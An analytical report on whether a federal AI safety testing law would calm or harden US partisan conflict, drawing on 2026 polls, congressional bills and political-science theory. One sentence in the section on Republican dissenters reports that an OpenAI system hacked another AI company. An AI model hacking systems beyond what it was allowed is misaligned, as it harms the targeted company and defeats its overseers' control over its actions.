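# Does Binding AI Safety Legislation Reduce Partisan Conflict over AI Risk?

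## What the question is and what would count as an answer

AI safety legislation is law meant to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or acting outside their makers' control. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which only a handful of companies build. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. The Illinois law requires independent safety audits every year. It is the first of its kind in the country, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). The United States Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026.

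People who follow the subject disagree about how a federal law would affect conflict between the parties. Suppose a statute required developers to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities before release. Some predict that the conflict would fade once the law was in force, because companies would hire testers and keep releasing models, politicians who had warned of ruin would have no evidence to cite, and candidates would gain little by promising repeal. Others predict that the law would give the parties something specific to fight over. The party that opposed it could campaign for repeal, blame the law for late products and accuse the regulator of overreach.

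The example is close to real bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress were considering in December 2026. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards.

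### Statutes, orders, rules and pledges

News coverage tends to run several kinds of "AI rules" together, and they differ in who must obey them and who can undo them.

A statute binds companies directly, and a public body or a court can enforce it. It is also hard to pass. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster and, if the president vetoes it, 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House. Repeal ordinarily has to go through the same process, so a statute can outlast the majority that passed it.

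An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. President Trump cancelled President Biden's AI order soon after taking office in 2025. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, points out that Biden's order contained no substantive safety mandates. Trump's own order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their strongest models before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that an early draft would reportedly have made such vetting mandatory, while the signed text states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing. A law firm's account, Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, describes "several abrupt reversals" before the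 order was signed, all within one administration.

An agency rule binds companies, but a regulator writes it under power granted by a statute. Much of a testing law would consist of such rules. Under the SAFE AI Act, for example, the government would set the safety standards after passage. A later administration could then loosen those standards without a vote in Congress, and anyone who counted only repeal votes would wrongly conclude that there was no partisan conflict.

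The voluntary pledge comes last. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to AI. It calls for internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by board committees. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Nobody can legally enforce it, however. The companies have since promised to hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, found no deadline for the auditors to finish.

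These differences limit what we can conclude from each episode. The quick end of Biden's order is weak evidence about a testing statute, because no president can cancel a statute alone. A quiet year under the accord would also give little support to the first prediction, because a company that dislikes the terms can leave without changing any law.

### Where party conflict can be measured

Partisan conflict can occur among voters, among elected officials, and among the companies, donors and pressure groups that try to influence them. It can fall in one of these groups while rising in another.

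Among voters, the basic measure of conflict is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of each party's supporters who hold a view. The useful evidence comes from asking voters the same question, in the same words, before and after a law takes effect. A shrinking gap on "keep the testing requirement" would count as evidence for the first prediction. How much voters care also matters, because a wide gap causes little conflict if the issue doesn't affect anyone's vote. When Leicht assessed the politics of AI in early 2025, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, voters approved of safety rules but gave them little priority. That has changed. In an exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, a majority called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

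Partisan conflict is better documented among officials than among voters. Signs that it had eased would be repeal bills that find no sponsors, budgets for the testing office that pass without a party-line vote, and former opponents who draft amendments to the law instead of campaigning against it. Members of both parties can also draft bills together before any law exists. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was working on a safety bill with two Republican senators, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. Officials need a separate measure because they can be further apart than the people who elect them, as a reporter's database of members' statements suggested in NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*.

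Money is the hardest of the three to interpret. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs, committees that may spend without limit if they act independently of candidates, at $72.3 million in the 2026 midterms. This spending does not divide neatly by party. The main industry network, Leading the Future, ran one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among its largest donors, yet OpenAI supported mandatory testing before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. A fall in spending would prove little by itself. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that the network reported no new donations for the third quarter of 2026, though the issue was contentious that autumn. Better evidence of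 reduced partisan conflict would be trade associations that stop asking for repeal, or donors on each side of the testing question who back candidates of both parties.

### Survival, support and the gap

People arguing about whether a law "worked politically" often conflate three results: the law stays in force, more people come to support it, and the parties' supporters move closer together in their views. Only the third means that partisan disagreement among voters has fallen.

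*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that illustrates the distinction. In the survey, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Majorities in both parties held this view, even though the parties differed by 24 points. The table uses those shares as the starting point for a hypothetical testing law and shows three made-up future scenarios. It assumes the parties are equal in size and leaves out independents.

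| Five years after passage | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Average | Partisan gap | Law still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 77% | 53% | 65% | 24 points | just passed |
| The law survives, nothing else improves | 75% | 41% | 58% | 34 points | yes |
| Average support rises, nothing else improves | 93% | 57% | 75% | 36 points | no |
| The gap narrows, nothing else improves | 58% | 48% | 53% | 10 points | no |

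None of these futures is far-fetched. In the first, Republican voters have turned against the law, but their senators lack the votes to repeal it. In the second, the law has grown more popular in both parties, though much faster among Democrats, and a new majority repeals it anyway because its donors care more about the law than its voters do. In the last, testing has turned out to be a formality, Democrats have lost interest in it, and hardly anyone minds when it ends. This last future is a problem for anyone who treats a narrow gap between the parties as success.

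### Who expects what

Those who want a law soon often base their case on timing. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* described AI in August 2026 as a rare important issue on which politicians and voters "are still making up their minds". If that is right, a bill can still win votes from both parties, and either party would have to attack its own work if it later opposed the law. Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants Congress to "turn the emerging bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk into law" before the 2028 election. Wiblin would begin with measures that already have support on both sides, such as whistleblower protections. A policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that lobbies for safety laws, pressed for a federal statute in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) and declared a "direct stake" in the outcome.

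The window may be narrower than Trahan suggests. In her essay, she presents the job as one for Democrats. Hashim and colleagues noted that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act with her, had not put his name to the revised version.

Salib also wants early laws. Writing about New York's bill in June 2025, he urged supporters of regulation to "take the W", meaning the win on offer, because dangerous systems might arrive before a better bill did. That argument would hold even if the law increased conflict between the parties. Much of the case for early legislation likewise doesn't depend on how laws affect partisanship, so evidence about that effect can't settle it.

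Leicht gives the clearest warning on the other side. Under the heading "Don't Drink From The Quick Win Chalice", he argues that safety advocates who attach themselves to broad state bills will be blamed for whatever goes wrong with them. If an unpopular clause drives three start-ups out of a state, opponents can cite the headline at the next hearing, and the earlier win becomes "ammunition for adversaries of safety policy". He objects specifically to those state bills, which he thought would do little for safety in return for the political damage. He also concedes that when a party adopts a cause, it can advance that cause once in power, and that outside extremely politicised areas it is "very difficult to roll back as much as you can pass".

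People who will accept partisan backing to get strong rules start from a similar concession. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) goes further and doubts that partisan backing does much harm. garrison argues that when a politician takes up a popular issue, it "makes them look better and doesn't make the issue look worse". As examples, garrison notes that Trump retreated on tariffs under partisan attack, and that Biden didn't loosen his border policy in response to Republican criticism of it. These examples are suggestive, but they involve pressure on a sitting president over policies that were unpopular at the time. They don't show what happens later, when a law has costs and the other party runs the agency that enforces it. In The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats*, a former Biden White House official makes the related argument that the administration's AI work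 lacked a public mandate, that the next administration dismantled it, and that Democrats should now make the issue theirs.

The disagreement became practical in June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have imposed binding duties and outside audits on the largest developers in exchange for overriding, or preempting, state laws on AI model development for three years. Safety advocates split over whether to accept it or wait for a Democratic Congress to pass something stronger, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Leicht favored accepting it, despite his warnings about quick wins. House Democrats signalled strong opposition, partly because they did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms. The bill was therefore caught up in party conflict even before a vote, despite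 having a sponsor from each party.

### The missing comparison

Suppose the partisan gap on testing is 24 points when a law passes and 30 points three years later. This increase doesn't show that the law made matters worse. If the gap would have reached 40 points without the law, the law reduced it by 10 points, but if it would have stayed at 24, the law added 6. The polls would be identical in both cases, and nobody can observe what the gap would have been if Congress had done nothing.

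There is reason to think that this other history includes growing conflict. State legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, some with solid support from both parties, but *How new issues become polarized* finds that opportunities for such cooperation have since become rarer. In 2026 the White House released a plan for federal legislation, which Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again* judged seemed designed to divide the loose coalition worried about AI. In September, in posts quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026), Trump blamed an "AI Hoax" on the "Radical Left" and likened it to a "Global Warming Scam". He gave his supporters this very clear cue when no federal safety statute existed.

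Still, it would be a mistake to assume that the upward trend will continue indefinitely. In the same month, Trump presented the accord with the six companies, and Gold reported the talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune. The United States since 2023 is also not a clear example of a country without AI rules, because Biden's order and the state laws came before the Republican reaction and partly caused it.

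Selection makes a law's effect on partisan conflict harder to judge. With Trump in office, a testing bill needs either his signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House in November 2026, by Wiblin's count, so even with every Democrat on board, an override would take 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. A bill that became law would do so because many Republicans had already accepted it, and any later drop in conflict might be due more to that agreement than to the law. The bias can also run the other way, if legislators pass binding rules only after an accident has set the parties against each other.

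When to start measuring is also debatable. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, those provisions would start to apply to companies in the autumn of 2028, at the height of a presidential campaign, and a poll taken then would reflect the effects of both the election and the law.

Researchers can partly address this problem. Several polls from before a law passed can show whether the partisan gap was already changing. Researchers can also compare states or countries that have a law with similar ones that don't, although places that pass laws differ from the others in other ways too. An experiment can tell one randomly chosen group that a rule is certain and another that it is still under debate. This provides the missing comparison, but only for individuals' opinions over a short time, and it doesn't show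 how party leaders and donors would respond.

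## Polls and congressional positions: how partisan AI risk was in late 2026

Researchers will need a baseline to tell whether a federal law changed partisan conflict over AI risk. In late 2026, that conflict was far greater in Washington than among voters. Most supporters of each party told pollsters they were worried about AI and wanted more rules, while the president opposed binding rules.

### What voters said in the autumn

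The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States. Majorities of both parties therefore held this view, despite a 22-point gap. Similar shares of each party said keeping AI under human control and protecting workers were extremely or very important aims for the government. The parties differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries.

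A telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, taken from 7 to 15 October, found a gap of almost the same size. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans said the US government should do more to regulate AI, as opposed to companies regulating themselves.

Politico's poll was taken during a public alarm, just after current and former employees of AI companies had warned that the technology could kill everyone. Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) breaks down the answers by 2024 presidential vote, with 72% on the left and 61% on the right rating the risk as moderate or higher. The gap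 was slightly wider on pausing development, which 58% on the left and 44% on the right supported. Respondents also split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the American lead.

Support was broadest for safety standards in general. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86% of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Even if every opponent was a Republican, 70% of Republicans did not object, assuming Republicans made up 30% of the sample.

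Other 2026 polls help show which questions divide the parties. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* covers a May poll of 1,002 registered voters. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI, and later that month Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, the starting point for the previous section's hypothetical law, had 1,330 respondents in February and March. Quinnipiac also asked about data centres, and WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) gives the party figures.

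| View | Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Rules should put the public interest ahead of innovation | Fox News, May | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | Politico, in The Blaze, September | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| AI development should pause | Politico, in The Blaze, September | 58% | 44% | 14 |
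| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | Pew Research Center, June | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia only) | Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, in Labow, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 |
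| Opposed to an AI data centre in one's own community | Quinnipiac, in WSHU, September | 85% | 55% | 30 |

Republicans and Democrats were fairly close on how dangerous AI is and on whether safety should come first. The gap roughly doubled on questions that involved the government's role or American leadership. It was widest on data centres, probably because they raise environmental concerns on which the parties already differ.

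Some of these answers also depend on who holds office. In early 2026 "the government" meant the Trump administration, so a Republican who said it had done too little was criticising a Republican president. The 24-point gap in the Annenberg survey may therefore overstate how far apart voters were on the rules themselves. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked a question closer to a testing law, which was whether the government should create a formal review of the most advanced models before their wide release. According to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans were in favour, a gap of 12 points.

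The two results on speed are harder to reconcile. YouGov found a gap of 5 points in early June, and AP-NORC found 22 in late September on nearly the same question. Republicans may have followed Trump, who spent part of September dismissing warnings about AI. But the two pollsters recruit respondents differently, and that alone can move a result by several points. A YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS also counts against a sudden split. It was taken from 16 to 18 September, when Trump's best-known attack was already public, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that views still didn't closely follow partisanship. I would put little weight on the apparent 17-point jump until one pollster has asked the question twice.

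 The earlier polls offer some help, because a few of them do repeat a question.

### Whether the gap has grown

Democrats have overtaken Republicans in worry about AI. Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) implies that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned in 2023. By June 2025, the shares were 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. Polls about catastrophe show a similar shift, although their wording varies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in May 2023 (Daily Maverick, 2023), 70% of Trump's voters and 60% of Biden's agreed that AI could threaten humankind. Two years later, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) showed Democrats ahead by 60% to 53%,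 and in Politico's 2026 poll the left was ahead by 11 points.

The size of a partisan gap can be misleading because it doesn't show which party is more skeptical. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in 2024 that the government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. The gap shrank from 16 points to 13, but the parties had switched places, a relative shift of 29 points. The obvious explanation is that the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican.

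The partisan gap grew most clearly in views of AI companies. In 2024, almost equal shares of Republicans (60%) and Democrats (59%) lacked confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the shares were 53% and 65%, a gap of 12 points. The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar divergence in a separate survey of corporate reputations.

The parties already differed on regulation when Republicans were the more worried side. Governing (2023) cites a Pew survey in which 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats feared that the government would go too far in regulating AI. In April 2025, Eichen and colleagues found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. They described the parties as "of one mind", partly because party made no significant difference once they controlled for traits such as age, education and ideology. But much of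 the difference between the parties is ideological, so controlling for ideology removes part of the disagreement they were trying to measure. The gap in Georgia in 2026 was 9 points wider than theirs, but that poll covered likely voters in one state and didn't ask about "strict" rules.

The partisan gap has also widened in polls that set safety against speed. In June 2024, 75% of each party preferred a careful approach to being first, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would keep safety rules even if development slowed. Politico's 14-point gap on a pause is wider still, but a pause is a much bigger demand than a rule, and the change in wording could account for the whole increase. The Annenberg survey is more useful for future comparisons because its researchers asked a new sample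 the same core questions in June and July 2026, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and could ask them again after a law passed.

### The president and the Republicans who disagree with him

The dispute among officials sharpened in mid-September, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for more government oversight. Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, argued that companies worried about the pace could slow down on their own. According to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed and proposed a summit with the companies as a first step.

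Later that month Trump signed the voluntary accord with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord did not rule out future regulation, though Trump encouraged "self-policing". Trump accepted outside safety auditors but objected to requiring them by law, so a Republican can favour testing and still vote against a testing law without contradicting him.

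Several Republicans went further. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI after one of its systems hacked another AI company. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said development had to slow so that government could catch up. Senator John Kennedy proposed a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their systems. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) explained that the bill needed unanimous consent to advance, and the Senate blocked it.

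The talks between Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, looked more promising, but they had stalled by 29 September. Their plan would have required companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee responsible, said that the two sides had not agreed on the bill and that the committee could not take it up before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Trump's opposition was therefore not the only obstacle, since even senators who wanted a narrow law and had the majority leader's support could not agree on its terms in time.

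Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, wanted to ban superintelligence, while others asked for a select committee or federal safety reviews. The National Law Review describes proposals ranging from technical standards to a federal charter for AI companies, modelled on bank charters.

### What the November result changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. From January they will be able to choose which bills reach a committee and summon executives to testify. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, has called for enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Her proposal comes close to a mandatory testing law.

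To pass a bill, Democrats would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, based on the 56 Senate seats that Wiblin counted. That looks possible, given how many Republican senators have sponsored or negotiated AI bills. A veto would be much harder to overcome, and Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Democrats could try to attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump would find hard to refuse. The National Law Review expects hearings and demands for documents to come first. If so, voters may watch a year or more of Democratic investigations before any law passes, and the partisan gap by then could be quite different from the one in the autumn polls.

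The result is also weak evidence of which party voters trusted on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

Besides the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, members of Congress had put forward several other proposals by December.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems |
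| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and let federal officials step in when a system causes harm |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Mike Lawler (R), Josh Gottheimer (D) | Direct the federal standards institute, NIST, to write standards for tracking AI agents and revoking their access |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Lori Trahan (D) | Make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person |
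| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, with prison terms of up to 20 years |

Bills with bipartisan sponsors can be strong. The AI Kill Switch Act would place a duty on companies and give officials the power to intervene. The Stop Rogue AI Act is milder because it relies on NIST standards and guidelines, which don't bind companies unless another law makes them compulsory. All the introduced bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

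### Why leaders divide when voters mostly agree

Even when most voters in each party agree, one party can have a large dissenting minority. In Georgia, 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more, but nearly four in ten did not say so. If that minority votes more reliably in primaries, or includes the party's donors, a Republican politician has good reason to side with it. Doing so loses few votes as long as few voters choose a party based on AI. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

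Party leaders also control what comes to a vote. Don Beyer, a Democrat who helps lead the congressional AI caucus, told AP in September that several bills had enough support to pass and called the delay "very much a leadership issue". Beyer had an interest in saying so, and nobody could test the claim without a vote, but it is consistent with the number of Republicans who had sponsored or cosponsored bills.

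Leaders must also decide what a law says, a choice most polls don't give voters. "Regulation" can mean protecting jobs or children as easily as testing for dangerous abilities. In its March 2026 plan, the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity prices and respect intellectual property. That plan might satisfy a voter who wants AI regulated, even though it would leave frontier models untested.

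In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults arguments for and against regulation, then asked about five proposals before Congress. Majorities found the arguments against regulation convincing but still backed the proposals. RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported government certification of AI systems, and that 82% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats supported audits of systems already in use. This is the best evidence that ordinary Republicans don't object to binding rules in principle. However, respondents weighed the policy arguments without a party cue, such as the president's opposition to a particular bill.

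A poll published in May by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, found that 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory AI testing and 17% preferred voluntary testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). Trump endorsed a voluntary scheme four months later, so Republicans asked the same question now may recognise the voluntary option as his.

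Polls about regulation in general also leave out who would enforce it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that in December 2025, 28% of voters wanted the industry to oversee AI, 26% the states and 24% Congress. A Democrat who favours testing might not want a Trump appointee to hold the SAFE AI Act's power to block releases, and a Republican might not want the next Democratic president's appointee to hold it. The partisan gap in support for the law could then reverse when the presidency changes parties, as the gap in confidence in the government did between 2024 and 2026, even if nobody changed their mind about testing.

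## Theory: how passing a law can calm or harden a party dispute

A new law can also widen the partisan gap in a poll without changing anyone's mind. Many polls ask whether the government should do more, and the answer depends on how much it already does. In the model from *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien, 1995), people want less additional policy once government has supplied more of it, much as a thermostat shuts off the heat once a room is warm enough.

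The model is R = P* − P, where P* is the policy a person wants, P is the policy in force and R is the person's demand for more policy. Someone with a positive R tells a pollster that the government should do more, and someone with a negative R thinks it has gone too far. If a law raises P and no one's P* changes, everyone's R falls by the same amount.

A made-up example shows how this can widen a partisan gap. The strictness of AI rules is measured on a scale from 0 to 10. The levels people want are normally distributed in each party, with a mean of 7 in Party A, a mean of 5 in Party B, and a standard deviation of 2 in both. If current policy is at 2, it is 2.5 standard deviations below Party A's mean and 1.5 below Party B's, so about 99% of A and 93% of B want stricter rules. Congress then passes a testing law that moves policy to 6. Policy is now half a standard deviation below A's mean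 and half a standard deviation above B's, so the shares wanting stricter rules fall to about 69% and 31%.

| Strictness of policy in force | Party A wants more | Party B wants more | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 93% | 6 points |
| 4 | 93% | 69% | 24 points |
| 6 | 69% | 31% | 38 points |
| 8 | 31% | 7% | 24 points |

The gap grows from 6 points to 38, even though no one's preferences have changed and the parties' averages are still 2 points apart on the scale. It is largest when policy lies midway between the two averages. It shrinks as policy moves past that point, because few people in either party still want more.

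The same voters look less divided if a pollster asks about repeal. Repeal would return policy from 6 to 2, so voters who prefer the option closer to their ideal would support it only if their ideal were below 4. That is true of 7% of Party A and 31% of Party B. Although 69% of Party B think the law goes too far, 69% would rather keep it than repeal it. The gap between the parties on keeping the law is 24 points, the same as it would have been on passing it, so a question about the testing requirement itself makes a better before-and-after comparison than a question about doing "more".

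The real gap probably has less room to grow than the invented one. The Annenberg survey found a 24-point gap between the parties on whether the government had done too little. If opinion in each party follows a bell curve of the same width, the two averages are about two-thirds of a standard deviation apart, and the gap on that question can't exceed 26 points however strict the rules become. A gap of 40 points after a law passed would mean that many people had changed their minds.

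Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about federal spending between 1977 and 1991. When Congress appropriated more for defence, public support for further increases fell. People reacted far more weakly to social spending, and mostly to the total rather than the budgets of particular programmes. The model worked poorly for crime, foreign aid and space exploration. The public reacted to Congress's decisions to spend and showed no separate reaction when the money was spent. If regulation works the same way, demand for more AI rules could drop as soon as a testing law passed, before any company had run a compulsory test.

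Regulation may not work the same way, because a budget is a single number that goes up or down, while a testing law is a set of duties that most voters will never read. P* also moves. Americans wanted more defence spending when they disliked the Soviet Union more, and a frightening AI incident could likewise leave people wanting more rules than before, despite a new law. Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner find in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the thermostat pattern fits partisan issues, while nonpartisan issues and slow cultural changes follow other patterns. This makes applying the model here circular, because how well it fits AI safety depends partly on whether AI safety has become a partisan issue. The model would be wrong for AI safety if a widely reported law passed, no incident followed, and demand for more rules didn't fall in either party.

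### Companies that have already paid

Policy feedback is the effect of an existing policy on later opinion, organisation and lawmaking. One form that can calm a dispute arises from money people have already spent. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, argues that people and companies make commitments in response to a law, and that these commitments raise the cost of reversing it. His main example is pensions. American workers' contributions pay for the pensions of current retirees, so a switch to private accounts would force one generation to pay for both its parents' pensions and its own. This helped stop Ronald Reagan from restructuring the system. In Britain, the equivalent scheme had not had time to mature, so Margaret Thatcher faced much less of a problem and moved many pensions into private hands.

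Pierson calls this lock-in and observes that it tends to "depoliticize issues". The alternatives come to seem so impractical that nobody fights for them. Four conditions favour lock-in, according to the economist Brian Arthur's work on technology: high set-up costs, costs that fall with practice, gains from doing what others do, and an expectation that the arrangement will last. A testing law would meet each of them to some extent. Developers would build secure facilities and hire evaluators, and the tests would get cheaper as staff learned to run them. If insurers and foreign regulators accepted the same test report, a company that stopped testing would lose standing with them as well as with Washington. Companies that expected the law to last would plan their releases around it.

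Still, the sunk costs look small next to those of a pension system. The leading developers already test their own models, and their evaluators could move to other work if the law were repealed. Repeal would also save developers money by ending compulsory testing, whereas retirees who lost a pension would lose income. Large developers might defend the law anyway, because it would impose the same costs on new competitors.

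A testing law would also create beneficiaries. Pierson describes how AARP, the main American lobby for older people, grew partly by selling insurance that filled the gaps in Medicare, the public health programme for the elderly. Firms that audit AI models could become a similar but smaller lobby, since a mandatory audit guarantees them customers. They would have a stronger interest in keeping audits compulsory than in making them tough, at least if the companies they audit choose and pay them.

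The regulator might also come to depend on the developers. Pierson notes that an interest group gains influence over a policy when the policy relies on information and skilled people that the group controls. AI developers control the models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. Their opposition could therefore fade because they had shaped the tests to suit themselves, which would be bad for safety even if it reduced conflict.

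Lock-in takes years, so complaints from companies in the first few months would not disprove it, but if companies were still paying for repeal campaigns after several years of compulsory testing, that would be strong evidence against it. Pierson expects policies to have the most influence where interest groups are not yet well established, because a small early advantage can grow. A testing law in 2023 would have met that condition better than one in 2027, which would face super PACs that have already spent tens of millions of dollars.

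### Leaving the decisions to an agency

Depoliticisation means moving an issue out of party conflict, often to an agency or expert body. In *Depoliticisation*, Flinders and Buller (2006) distinguish three tactics. Politicians can hand decisions to an arm's-length body, tie themselves to a fixed rule, or persuade the public that the matter is outside their control. The decisions remain political in that some people gain and others lose, but voters find it harder to blame a particular politician for them.

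A testing law could combine an independent body with a fixed rule. Congress might forbid the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, then leave specialists to decide how to measure that help. Few members would gain much from having an opinion on the measurement. If delegation works, members should seldom take public positions on particular models, and votes on AI testing should rarely follow party lines.

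Whether a law calms or hardens a party dispute depends largely on who makes the final decision. Under the SAFE AI Act, that would be the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, so the other party could attack every blocked release as an act of the administration. The revised FRONTIER Act would put independent evaluators between the president and the test results. This is better for limiting partisan conflict, but without binding federal standards the evaluators would have less to enforce.

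Delegation can also move a party dispute to the agency without ending it. The Senate confirms agency heads, and Congress sets their budgets and summons them to hearings. If those votes and hearings divided the parties while the statute went unchallenged, delegation would have failed to calm the dispute. The agency might even become a cause of conflict. *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (Wamsley, 2024) notes that recent research has turned to a growing backlash against government by experts, associated with populist politics. A president who has called warnings about AI a hoax could easily campaign against the officials whose job is to look for the danger.

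Delegation could also make the issue less interesting to the public. Before Congress votes, reporters can ask which way a wavering senator will go, but that story ends with the vote. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem, demands action and then loses interest as the cost and difficulty of solving it become clear. If AI testing followed this cycle, coverage would fall in the months after the signing, and fewer voters would call AI a major factor in their vote. The partisan gap might not change at all, but it would matter less at elections.

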